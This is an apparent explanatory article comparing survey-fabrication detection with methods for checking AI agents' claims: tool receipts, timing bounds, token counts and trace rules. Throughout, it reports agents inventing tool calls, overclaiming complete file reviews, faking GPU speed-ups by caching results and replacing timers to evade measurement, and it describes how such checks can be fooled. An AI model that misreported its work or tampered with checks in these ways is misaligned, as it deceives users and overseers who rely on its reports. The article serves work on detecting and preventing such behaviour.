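The agent replies: "Alice sent you three emails this week. You have no meetings on Friday. I've written back to tell her you're free." It tags the three claims with R1, R2 and R3.

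| Claim | Receipt cited | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sent three emails | R1 | Valid signature, 3 results | Supported |
| There are no meetings on Friday | R2 | Valid signature, but 2 results instead of 0 | Contradicted |
| The agent wrote back to Alice | R3 | No such receipt | Fabricated call |

The last claim would be harder to catch if the agent had cited R1 for it. R1 exists and its signature is valid, so the checker would also have to notice that R1 records a search, not a sent message. If the agent had added that Alice sounded worried, the checker could confirm that her emails exist, but not that she was worried.

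### How well they perform

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* tested NabaOS on 1,800 prepared agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It reports that NabaOS detected 91 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the clean responses. Detection rates were highest for invented tool calls (94.2 per cent) and false claims that nothing was found (91.3), and lower for wrong facts (89.1), wrong counts (87.6), inferences presented as facts (82.3) and invented sources (78.4).

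These figures aren't quite consistent. Each type of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six, which is about 87 per cent. The system also missed some invented calls, which is strange because looking up an ID that does not exist should always fail. The misses may come from other steps, such as picking out the claims.

A bigger reservation is that the researchers planted the errors. To create an invented tool call, they inserted a reference to a receipt ID that did not exist, which is what the system checks for. A real agent might cite the wrong receipt or none at all. The system also relies on the model to include the required tags, which 85 to 92 per cent of responses did, depending on the model. It treats the rest as ungrounded, which is cautious but would flag a lot of genuine work. Ungrounded claims in the test were correct 71.2 per cent of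 the time, so a missing receipt is a reason to check a claim, not proof that it is false. Claims rated "Fully Verified", the highest category, were correct 98.7 per cent of the time.

Checking a response added about 12 milliseconds and required no further calls to a model. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers added three to five seconds and caught 45 per cent of the errors.

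### Why not zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For AI, the statement is usually that a particular model produced a particular output. A company could prove this without publishing its model, and the user could check the proof without running the model again.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* objects to zero-knowledge proofs partly because of the computation they require. One system it discusses takes minutes to produce a proof for each query, another is thousands of times slower than running the model, and such systems typically need specialised hardware. That rules them out for an assistant that has to answer within a second or so.

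Its more important objection is that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a model's computation was correct without showing that its answer is true. If a model invents an account balance, the proof can show only that this model produced that balance. Faster proofs would not change this.

This is a good argument for using receipts against fabrication, but zero-knowledge proofs serve different purposes. They can expose a company that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, which receipts cannot do. They are also meant for users who do not trust whoever runs the model. NabaOS receipts require that trust, because anyone who holds the secret key can sign a false receipt.

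### Receipts from the outside service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the service that receives an agent's call should sign the record of it. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log designed to expose any later change. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key, but only the service holds the private key needed to sign, so neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt.

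Sello also avoids relying on the service's own timestamps, because someone who steals a service's key could backdate a forged receipt. It uses the time the public log accepted a receipt to determine whether the receipt came before the key's cancellation.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.28, not counting the time to send it to the log. The main obstacle is that no service issues these receipts, and Figuera concedes that none currently has a reason to. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. A missing receipt makes an agent's claim to have called a service suspicious only if the service reliably issues receipts and the log reliably returns them.

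A simpler version already works on a small scale. wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* describes an experiment in which 78 agents had to find a formatting tool on a company's website and use it. The site signed each successful response and its timestamp. The experimenter accepted a claimed success only if the signature was valid, the timestamp fell within that round of the experiment, and no other agent had submitted the same signature. The last two conditions stop an agent from reusing an old success or copying another agent's. Fifty-three successes met all three conditions.

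The signatures were as useful for confirming true claims as for catching false ones. One agent reported success with a log listing a single request, although the task required at least two. The log was invented, and a reviewer relying on it alone would have rejected the work, but the signature showed that the agent had succeeded.

A signature on successful responses cannot expose a false report that something does not exist. In one round, five of eight agents reported that the site had no such tool, when it was running at an address they had not tried. The post maintains that failures need no checking because a failed agent has no signature to show, but that holds only for checking whether the agent succeeded.

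### What a receipt cannot show

A receipt can be genuine even if the agent made the wrong tool call. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent with access to a factory's quality records. When asked about problems at the bonding station, it searched for BOND-1, a station that did not exist. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In NabaOS, this claim would have had a valid receipt showing zero results, which is what the checker requires for a claim that nothing was found. In one experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43 per cent of the identifiers it entered.

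Wrong inputs often lead to wrong answers without leaving any error in the log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* replaced one input in an agent's first tool call with a valid but incorrect one, such as Manchester for London. In runs where every call then executed normally, 71 per cent of the answers were wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the same tasks without the change. The agents rarely noticed the error and repeated the call with the correct input. A checker could catch many of these cases by comparing the input with the user's request, but only if it has the input itself and not just a hash. It would need a separate check to establish whether the agent made all the calls the task required, in a sensible order.

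A receipt also can't show that the agent used the result. An agent might search for a company's share price, ignore the result and give a figure from its training data. If the two figures agree, the receipt will appear to support the answer. Wang and colleagues treat an answer's dependence on a result as something a checker must always infer. One way to do this is to rerun the step with the result removed or changed and see whether the answer changes. This takes far more work than looking up a receipt, so it probably makes sense only for important claims.

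Finally, the service may report a success that did not happen. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie* describes several ways this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A mail provider may return "success" once it has queued a message, even if the message never goes out. A tool that creates an invoice and emails it may create the invoice, fail to email it and still return a single "success". Some services send an error message inside a reply whose status code means "OK", and a harness that checks only the code will log a success.

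In these cases the agent has honestly reported what it was told, and even a receipt signed by the service would only confirm that the service sent the reply. tianpan.co recommends that the harness itself check for the promised change before reporting success to the model, for example by reading the account balance after a refund.

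## Timing

A log that the worker cannot edit shows when each step began and ended, so it can reveal work that was done too quickly. Survey organisations look for interviews that were too short, because an interviewer can invent answers faster than a respondent can give them. The same check works on an AI agent only where something other than the agent limits how fast it can work.

### Timing measures in surveys

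Total duration is the simplest measure, but honest interviews differ in length. A retired respondent, for example, may skip thirty questions about work. Dividing the duration by the number of questions asked adjusts for this, but it can miss partial fabrication. The two interviewers on the German Job Vacancy Survey who miscoded a filter question could have asked all the remaining questions at a normal pace. Their interviews would then have a short total duration but a normal time per question.

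Survey organisations also check when interviews take place. DeMatteis and colleagues note that less sophisticated fabricators may complete interviews at odd hours or in large batches. Batched interviews have short gaps between them. If two addresses are forty minutes apart by road and the second interview begins five minutes after the first ends, at least one timestamp or location is wrong.

Interviewers under pressure to meet a target may fabricate interviews near the deadline. DeMatteis and colleagues describe work on the US National Health Interview Survey in which Bushery and colleagues found three counts promising: interviews completed in a single day, interviews completed in the last two days of the interview period, and addresses coded as ineligible in those two days. The last count could expose an interviewer who clears leftover addresses by falsely coding them as ineligible.

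Bushery and colleagues recommended re-interviews for anyone more than three standard deviations from the average. A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 3 in 1,000 honest interviewers will fall beyond that limit by chance. Interviewers with few cases have averages that vary more, so they produce more false alarms.

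Re-interviews find more fabrication when they are targeted using flags like these. Krejsa and colleagues flagged interviewers on several indicators, including the share of cases they completed at the end of the period. Re-interviews aimed at the outliers identified 10 falsifying interviewers in 1,737 cases, whereas random re-interviews identified one in 1,706 cases. It is unclear how much the timing indicator contributed to this difference. Weinauer (2019) describes a tool for finding telephone interviewers with irregular answers or time patterns, and also reports that follow-up calls are far more effective on flagged cases than on random ones. But Schwanhäuser stresses that statistical flags only mark interviewers as "at risk". For example, an interviewer may complete many cases on the final weekend simply because people were at home.

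### Reading-time thresholds

A more exact method sets a minimum time for each question:

minimum time = number of words ÷ fastest plausible reading pace

Interviewers usually speak at about three words per second, so a limit of four leaves some room for fast readers. At four words per second, a 24-word question takes at least 6 seconds to read aloud. An interviewer who left the screen after 3 seconds almost certainly did not read out the whole question, let alone wait for an answer.

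Survey organisations have used time thresholds to flag questions that interviewers may not have read properly. A Saudi mental health survey flagged any question that took less than a second, and a Chinese survey set a minimum of 110 milliseconds per character, or 5.5 seconds for a 50-character question. *The Accuracy and Utility of Using Paradata to Detect Interviewer Question-Reading Deviations* (Kelley, 2019) tested similar or finer thresholds against recordings from a British household survey. Kelley coded how faithfully interviewers had read 10,345 questions and found major deviations in 13 per cent of cases, such as leaving out a key noun or a definition the respondent needed.

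The table gives the results for three reading paces. The last two columns follow from Kelley's figures.

| Pace used for the threshold | Major deviations flagged | Other questions wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words per second | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| 3 words per second | 63% | 17% | 36% |
| 4 words per second | 47% | 7% | 50% |

The four-words-per-second check had the highest overall accuracy of all the methods, 87.2 per cent. But a check that never flagged anything would have scored almost the same, because 87 per cent of the questions contained no major deviation.

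Kelley then asked whether the flags could at least pick out the interviews worth listening to. At a threshold of four words per second, they picked out 132 of the 139 interviews with a major deviation, but also 12 of the 29 without one. A supervisor would still have had to review 86 per cent of all interviews.

More elaborate methods did no better. One compared the time spent on each question with the average for that question. Another used a statistical model that also adjusted for the respondent and the interviewer's usual pace. Adjusting for usual pace seems unwise when looking for fabrication, because it makes an interviewer who rushes every interview look more normal.

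Kelley's interviews were real, so the study measured careless reading and not fabrication. Someone who invents a whole interview may click through dozens of questions in a second or two each. That is probably much easier to spot than a few missing words, but the study did not test it. Its timestamps were also in whole seconds, which is coarse for short questions.

Fabricated work can also take too long. An interviewer may stop to think up plausible answers, or leave the questionnaire open over lunch because the software records the time. Kelley's results suggest that a simple upper limit would not catch this. When a question took more than one second per word, the interviewer had made a major deviation only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for all questions. Most slow questions probably needed more thought or explanation.

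### Physical limits on an agent's speed

The reading threshold works because people can only speak so fast. That limit doesn't apply to an agent, but its tools still take time to run. Suppose a program's tests need 240 seconds of processor time and the agent's machine has eight processors. The tests will take at least 30 seconds, even if they divide perfectly among the processors. If the log shows that the test command finished in two seconds, the agent did not run the full set afresh. It may have run only a few tests, or the testing software may have reused stored results.

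Researchers have worked out such limits most carefully for GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Developers now ask agents to make these programs faster, and agents sometimes report speed-ups that are not real. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) calculates the shortest possible running time from the work a program must do and the speed of the hardware:

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

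For one problem, *SOL-ExecBench* calculated a minimum running time of 0.06 milliseconds on a particular chip. If an agent's program appears to finish in 0.03 milliseconds, either the program is skipping work or the calculation is wrong, so *SOL-ExecBench* treats the result as an "audit signal" and checks for both. The calculation uses only the size of the data, so a program could beat the limit legitimately by exploiting repeated values.

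*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that reported false speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because their programs stored the answer on the first run and returned it on every later one. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, reproduced the problem by letting a test reuse its inputs. One program that stored its result scored a speed-up of 5,309 times on reused inputs but only 20 times on new ones. A speed-up of 20 times might pass as good engineering, so changing the inputs is a useful check even when the timing looks possible.

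The agent also must not be able to alter or evade the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* found agents that replaced the timing functions or moved work to places the timer did not cover. Interviewers could do something similar, though less drastic, when the software let them edit the time of a call record.

A run time below the physical minimum is strong evidence that something is wrong, but most cheating doesn't break this limit, so a time above it is only weak evidence of honest work. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flagged programs that ran more than 10 per cent faster than the calculated minimum time. The check rarely flagged anything, because most of the dishonest programs were not that fast. A second model that read the code caught many more. In one set-up with GPT-5.2, ignoring that model's findings would have raised the average speed-up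 from 2.85 to 5.34 times.

### Counting what the agent read

A model can read only as much of a document as the harness loads into its context, which is the text available to the model when it writes its next step. The trace records how much text the harness loaded.

Suppose an agent reports that it has read 40 papers of about 12,000 tokens each, or about 480,000 tokens in total, but the trace shows that its tools returned only 60,000 tokens of paper text. The agent can have read at most five papers in full. It might instead have loaded the first 1,500 tokens of all 40, roughly an abstract and part of an introduction. The checker needs to see which files the text came from to tell these two cases apart.

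The checker also has to avoid counting the same text more than once. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents normally send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the agent in the example loads its 60,000 tokens and then takes ten more steps, the model processes that text ten more times. The bill will show at least 600,000 input tokens, which looks like more than enough for all 40 papers.

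Budanaz and colleagues count new input, repeated input and output separately. For one model, two harnesses used about the same number of tokens when each piece of text was counted once, but one used 2.34 times as many as the other when every repetition was counted. Only the first appearance of a text is relevant when checking an agent's claim about what it read.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, applied a check of this sort to 12 models. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set fitted into every model's context, so the agents had room to read all the files. The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool had given the agent at least one line that appeared nowhere else. Opening a folder or naming a file was not enough.

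Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In about half of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another quarter it did not mention the untouched files. A separate model classified the claims, and the file counts came directly from the traces. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

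The amount an agent reads may have little to do with the size of its task. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) found that agents searching for security flaws read a median of 12 to 17 files whatever the size of the project. That was 54 per cent of the files in small projects and 0.2 per cent in the largest. Comparing the number of files read with the number in the project clearly separates a thorough review from a superficial one, which the count alone cannot do.

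A low count can still have an honest explanation. The agent may have given some papers to sub-agents, which is why Smyth and colleagues added the sub-agents' reading to the total. A tool may also have passed each paper to another model and returned only a summary, in which case the checker needs that model's log too.

The log may be incomplete. *Hearsay* (2026) compared harness records with what the models had sent and received. In 33 of 395 records, it found errors that could mislead a reader, mostly tool calls missing from the records of one harness, SWE-agent. If a call that loaded a file is missing, an honest claim to have read the file will look false. Before accusing an agent of skipping a file, a checker should confirm that the harness records every call, including calls made in parallel.

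### Why an agent's pace says little about effort

An interviewer's pace is informative partly because people work at roughly similar speeds, which agents don't. Budanaz and colleagues chose not to compare running times between set-ups because the models were served at such different speeds. Kimi-K2.7 needed up to 32 hours to use the same token allowance as the other models. A model can also slow down when many people are using it.

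Agents can also do several things at once, so overlapping steps are not suspicious in the way that overlapping interviews by one person would be. An agent can start ten 30-second searches together and have all the results after 30 seconds. The minimum time for a whole run can therefore include only steps that have to wait for one another, such as downloading a file and then testing it. Stored results shorten the time further, since a page the agent fetched an hour ago may load instantly.

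A believable duration is much weaker evidence that an agent did its work than that an interviewer did. Padding an invented interview takes the interviewer real time, but an agent can call a command that does nothing for 50 minutes, using perhaps a few dozen tokens.

Odd hours are not suspicious for software that runs day and night. The closest counterpart to a fieldwork deadline is probably a limit on tokens or steps, and an agent might cut corners as it approaches one. But agents also stop early when they have room to continue. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting*, agents with special search instructions typically stopped on the largest projects with a third of their context unused.

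Token counts avoid the problem of differing speeds, but they are also a poor measure of effort. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. For the same model and problem, the longest run used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. Accuracy was usually best at intermediate token counts. In the runs that used more tokens, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, which suggests that they were stuck. These models were from 2025, but Budanaz and colleagues also found large differences between runs of newer models under identical conditions.

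Task difficulty explains little of the variation in token use. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7 per cent of the problems experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. According to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), agents also wrote 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens for the same problem in OCaml as in Python, depending on the model. A threshold based on typical token use would need separate settings for the model, the harness and the language, and would still flag many honest runs.

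Unusually high token use may be a better reason to check an agent's work than unusually low use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews several studies in which failed attempts used more tokens than successful ones, with the extra tokens going to repeated file views and retries. A false claim of success requires a failure, so such claims may be more common in runs with high token use. This is an inference, since the studies examined whether agents succeeded and not what they reported.

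### Tokens that users cannot see

Many providers hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary, but charge for all of it, so users can't count the tokens themselves. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could exploit this by reporting too many tokens or by padding the reasoning with irrelevant text. Services that run agents could also inflate the number of calls.

Researchers have proposed two ways to audit hidden token counts. In *CoIn* (2025), an independent auditor checks the number of hidden tokens using fingerprints of the text, then checks whether samples of the reasoning are relevant to the answer. This method detected up to 94.7 per cent of inflated counts. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), needs no access to the reasoning. It estimates from the question and answer how many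 tokens the model should have used, so a much larger bill looks suspicious.

Like a reading-time threshold, PALACE uses visible text to estimate how much work should have been done. But the same answer can follow from a little reasoning or a lot, whereas a question's length sets a firm minimum on the time needed to read it aloud. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later defeated both audits and argued that any such audit is unreliable if the audited company supplies the evidence.

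Even an accurate count of hidden tokens would help little in detecting fabrication. It would show that the model wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning about the 40 papers, but not that it opened any of them.

### Which checks can contradict a claim

A timing check can contradict a claim only if the claimed work has a known minimum duration and the record is complete. Otherwise, it can only suggest what to investigate. The survey verdicts below follow from how interviews work and from Kelley's results. The agent verdicts combine the measurements above with inference, because most of the studies did not test whether timing can detect false reports.

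| Check | Strength | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Two interviews too close together for the journey between them | Contradiction | A wrong clock or address |
| A question answered faster than anyone could read it aloud | Hint for one question, strong evidence if it happens throughout an interview | Shortened wording, or timestamps in whole seconds |
| Short interviews, odd hours or a burst before the deadline | Hint | Skipped questions, or respondents' own schedules |
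| A test run shorter than its minimum processor time allows | Contradicts a claim to have run every test afresh | Stored results or a badly calculated minimum |
| No text from a file the agent says it read | Contradiction | Reading by a sub-agent, or calls missing from the log |
| Less text loaded than the documents contain | Contradicts a claim of full reading | Summaries by another model, or a wrong estimate of length |
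| An agent's total time or token use | Weak hint | Model speed, parallel calls, stored results and ordinary variation |

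## Order, skipped steps and copied work

An interviewer can work at a normal pace and still skip much of the questionnaire. The order in which the interviewer went through the questions can reveal this, and the order of an agent's tool calls can likewise reveal skipped steps.

### Shortcuts through filter questions

Two interviewers on the German Job Vacancy Survey miscoded a filter question, recording firms as having no vacancies, which removed many of the follow-up questions. *Revision and new data quality concept due to deviant interviewer behavior* (Bossler, Gürtzgen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 75 per cent of all interviews from April to June 2021 took this shorter route. The figure was 97 per cent for one interviewer and about 66 per cent for the others. Because that interviewer conducted 2,534 of the 9,039 interviews, their work raised the overall rate. Comparing each interviewer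 with everyone else is therefore better than using an average that includes their own work.

The survey institute found the case when routine checks showed that its estimate of the number of vacancies in Germany was implausibly low. Audio recordings confirmed the suspicion. The research institute responsible for the survey only then requested the paradata, which its contract had not covered. The paradata exposed the second interviewer, who had 87 per cent short interviews in early 2020, compared with about 70 per cent overall.

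The institute deleted everything the two had collected, including 3,399 of the 8,549 interviews from the first quarter of 2020. In the two quarters where the deletions made the most difference, the estimated number of vacancies rose to about the level in a separate sample unaffected by the fabrication.

Pay and supervision may influence how often interviewers take such shortcuts. *Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions?* (Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman, 2015) found that face-to-face interviewers on a German survey recorded fewer answers that triggered follow-ups as they gained experience. They were paid per case and lightly monitored. Telephone interviewers, who were paid hourly and monitored more closely, recorded more. The study cannot separate the effects of pay, monitoring and the telephone. Both fabricators on the Job Vacancy Survey worked by telephone, so telephone work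 does not guarantee honesty.

Not all fabricators give answers that avoid follow-up questions. Schwanhäuser examined a German survey of refugees with three confirmed fabricators, who had invented most of their fabricated interviews completely. The number of follow-up questions triggered ranked third of 32 indicators when a statistical model combined them all, but only 27th on its own. One of the three fabricators scored strongly in the opposite direction to the one expected. Someone who invents a whole interview perhaps loses little time by inventing a few more answers.

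### How hard partial fabrication is to find

Schwanhäuser also studied partial fabrication in PASS, a German survey on work and welfare that interviews the same households every year. The organisers had tightened their checks when the pandemic forced face-to-face interviewers to work by telephone from home. Re-interviews and audio recordings then confirmed that two interviewers had skipped or invented parts of the questionnaire. One had worked on the survey for nine annual rounds and the other for six. Because workloads were limited, their interviews made up less than 1 per cent of the data.

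Schwanhäuser tested whether twenty statistical methods would have caught the two interviewers in the latest round, which had about 225 interviewers. Seven methods flagged the first and ten the second, but only five flagged both. The table shows some of the results.

| What the method looked for | First interviewer | Second interviewer | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short interviews | Caught | Caught | 7 |
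| Many matching answers within one interviewer's cases | Caught | Caught | 12 |
| Repeated answer patterns in questions on leisure | Caught | Caught | 12 |
| Repeated answer patterns in questions on life satisfaction | Missed | Missed | 12 |
| Exact duplicates | Missed | Missed | 0 |
| A change in the interviewer's answer patterns since the previous round | Missed | Missed | 22 |

In the refugee survey, by contrast, two standard methods of grouping similar interviewers each caught all three fabricators. The surveys differ in other ways, but partial fabrication should be harder to find because an average over a whole interview mixes real answers with invented ones, and the real answers mask the invented ones. The results for the two sets of leisure and satisfaction questions may differ because the interviewers invented only some sections, although nobody knows which.

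Three methods for detecting fabrication in a panel failed to catch either interviewer. They relied on a common assumption among survey researchers that fabrication would be easy to spot in a panel, because invented answers should not fit what the same person said a year earlier. Both interviewers' work had become more suspicious gradually over the years, so there was no sudden change to find.

Twenty-nine other interviewers were also outliers on at least three methods, though only four were outliers on six or more. Some of the 29 may have been fabricating too, since the survey could confirm fabrication only in the cases it had investigated.

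### Rules for an agent's trace

An agent's trace makes skipped steps easier to find because it records each tool call separately. If the task has a known procedure, a checker can write it as rules and test the trace against them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does this with linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen before, after or throughout a sequence of events.

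Their first example is an agent that answers questions about a program's code. Its trace must satisfy three rules:

- The agent searches the code before giving its final answer.
- It calls the tool that reads a file.
- Every entity in the answer, such as a file name or function, appears in the result of some tool call.

An agent satisfies all three by searching, reading the right file and answering from it. It breaks all three if it gives the same answer from memory, even if the answer is correct.

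The language can also express rules that apply throughout a run. One example is:

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point in the run" and F means "now or at some later point", so whenever the agent searches, it must eventually cite something. A run of search, cite, search would fail because no citation follows the second search. A useful rule of the same form for programming agents is that they must run a test at some point after every edit. An agent would break this rule if it ran the tests, edited the program again and, without retesting, reported that the final version passes.

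The third rule in the list, which they call grounding, can be written as:

for every e in ent(answer), e is in out(trace)

Here ent(answer) is the set of file paths, identifiers and numbers in the answer, and out(trace) is the set found in the tool outputs logged by the harness.

The harness can enforce some rules by blocking a bad call before executing it. For example, if the agent must search before answering, the harness can block an answer that arrives without a search. If a rule only requires a step to happen eventually, the harness can check it only at the end of the run, because the agent still has time to comply until then.

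Each rule has a weight, and a run receives a compliance score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

If a procedure has rules with weights of 4, 3 and 1 and the agent breaks only the first rule, the agent scores 1 − 4/8, or 0.5.

### What rule checking found

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as applying a tool to every item in a list and adding up the results. The tools did simple arithmetic, and each task needed 2 to 50 tool calls. The table gives the results for four of the models.

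| Model | Passed the check on the full order of calls | Average compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 0.617 | 32.5% |

All seven models did worst on the full order of calls. They did much better on the number of calls to each tool, passing 86 to 98 per cent of those checks.

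DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually broke the prescribed order and still got the right answer. The arithmetic tools returned the same result for the same input whenever the agent called them, so a different order often did no harm. A checker should require a particular order only where a later step depends on an earlier one, or it will flag a lot of honest work.

Enforcing the rules by blocking calls that broke them had mixed effects. In one setting, the harness blocked the call and issued a warning, but the agent could override the block by immediately repeating the call. This raised compliance for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867, but raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. For three models, this led to lower compliance than either the first setting or no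 enforcement, because the agents lost the chance to recover.

A separate experiment tested the grounding rule on 1,917 traces from three models. The agents had tools for reading files and had to say where a function or class was defined in public software projects. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but none of those correct answers passed the grounding rule. The models had probably remembered the projects from training. Across the models, accuracy under this prompt fell from 52 per cent on popular projects to 24 per cent on obscure ones, which fits that explanation, although the projects also differed in size. A user who checked only popular projects would overestimate how well the agent worked.

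Telling the agents to answer only from retrieved evidence increased the share of answers that passed, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals. A refusal names no entities, so it passes automatically. That is reasonable when checking for fabrication, since an agent that declines to answer has not invented anything, but it means the pass rate doesn't measure work done.

The grounding rule also agreed poorly with a second model that judged whether the trace supported each answer. The two gave the same verdict on 77.6 per cent of traces, which is barely better than chance because both rejected most answers. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer, but their figures do not really support this. The rule passed 20.9 per cent of answers and the judge passed 6.4 per cent. Given how often the two agreed, about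 three in five of the answers the judge passed must have failed the rule. Either the judge was too lenient on those answers, or the rule, which compares text, missed entities that were written differently in the answer and the tool's output. A failed grounding check is a reason to look at the trace, but it doesn't prove that the agent made something up.

### Learning what normal runs look like

Writing the rules takes time and knowledge of the task. Elkoussy and Perez generated theirs automatically from correct runs of artificial tasks, but most real tasks have no correct run to use as a reference. Another approach is to learn from past runs what normal work looks like and flag departures from it, much as survey organisations compare interviewers with one another.

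*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. In normal runs, the agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then calls the tools for the relevant departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might be sent to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. From runs in both orders, the system learns that the order of the departments can vary but the order of the first two steps cannot.

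It then checks a new run in two stages. The first checks structure and would flag an agent that called the orthopaedics tool before looking up any symptoms. The second checks meaning and would flag an agent that followed a familiar sequence but sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The abnormal runs broke the usual order or made no sense as a sequence. The system's F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of abnormal runs caught with the share of flags that were correct. The system is meant to catch attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output, so these scores may not carry over to agents that skip steps and claim to have done them.

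Learned norms also depend on the agent having worked honestly in past runs. If it has always skipped a tedious check, skipping it will look normal. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned between tools, so a fabricated run among its examples could permanently widen what it accepts. A system that kept learning from the recent work of the two PASS interviewers would likewise have come to accept each small change as normal.

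A simpler version learns only which tools an agent normally uses. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a checker that sends a weather agent ordinary questions and records that it calls the weather service each time. If the agent then describes the weather in Tokyo without calling the service, the checker flags the answer. Red Hat gives no measured results and says the method is harder to apply to agents with dozens of tools, some of which they rarely need. The checker also leaves failed tool calls out of the scoring because, Red Hat argues, they reflect the service and not the agent. But what an agent does after a failed call can matter a great deal.

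### Acting after a failed lookup

Suppose an airline's agent must look up the fare rules before issuing a refund. The lookup fails, and the agent issues the refund anyway. The calls are in the right order, so a check on order alone would pass this run. The rule has to require that the lookup succeeded.

*Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* presents APIFault, a test for this situation. It makes a lookup fail when the agent needs it, leaves the task, tools and simulated customer unchanged, and examines what the agent did after the first failure. A change to the database counts as supported only if the agent got the necessary information from a successful tool call, or from the customer where the rules allow the customer to provide it.

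In the airline tasks, agents that tried to work around the failure could complete the task and still make unsupported changes. For example, a refund may turn out to be correct even though the agent had no basis for issuing it at the time. This makes APIFault a useful complement to checking the outcome. Instructing agents to stop, hand the case to a person or run a fresh check reduced the unsupported changes but shifted work from the agent to people.

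APIFault depends on knowing that the lookup failed. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with services that report success but return a well-formed, wrong answer. In one set of tasks, the agent counts the records in a 400-record catalogue that match two or three conditions. A faulty service might drop one condition or ignore the word "not", and it makes the same mistake every time the agent asks. An agent that reports the resulting number has done everything in the right order and fabricated nothing. Comparing related answers could expose some of these faults. For instance, the records that match both A and B can never outnumber those that match A.

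### Near-duplicate interviews and the 85 per cent rule

A copied interview may contain every step in a plausible order, but its answers will closely match those of another interview. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but a careful fabricator changes a few answers, like the interviewer in Kuwait who altered every tenth one. To find these near-duplicates, Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins proposed scoring each respondent by the highest percentage of questions answered identically by any other respondent. If Anna's answers match Ben's on 75 per cent of questions and Carla's on 25 per cent, Anna's score is 75. A dataset is suspect if more than 5 per cent of respondents score above 85.

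The limit is based partly on simulated surveys with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, where both answers were apparently equally likely. The average score was 66 per cent, and no score exceeded 85 per cent in 100,000 simulations. Two long-running American surveys also had almost no scores above 85 per cent. About one in five of the international surveys tested failed the rule.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, disputed this in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016), pointing out that real questions rarely divide people evenly. If two people have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, they will agree on all 100 less than 1 per cent of the time, but on at least 85 of them more than 99 per cent of the time.

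They repeated the simulation but let the popularity of each answer vary at random. None of the data were falsified, but in the typical survey with 1,000 respondents and 60 questions, 15 per cent of respondents were now above the limit. With 20 questions, the figure was 91 per cent. Fewer answer options and larger samples also produced more matches.

Real surveys showed the same problem. In four American telephone surveys that Pew had closely monitored, between 12 and 39 per cent of respondents were above the limit. In a religion survey, 39 per cent of Mormons were above it, compared with 1 per cent of Jews, and both groups answered the same 41 questions.

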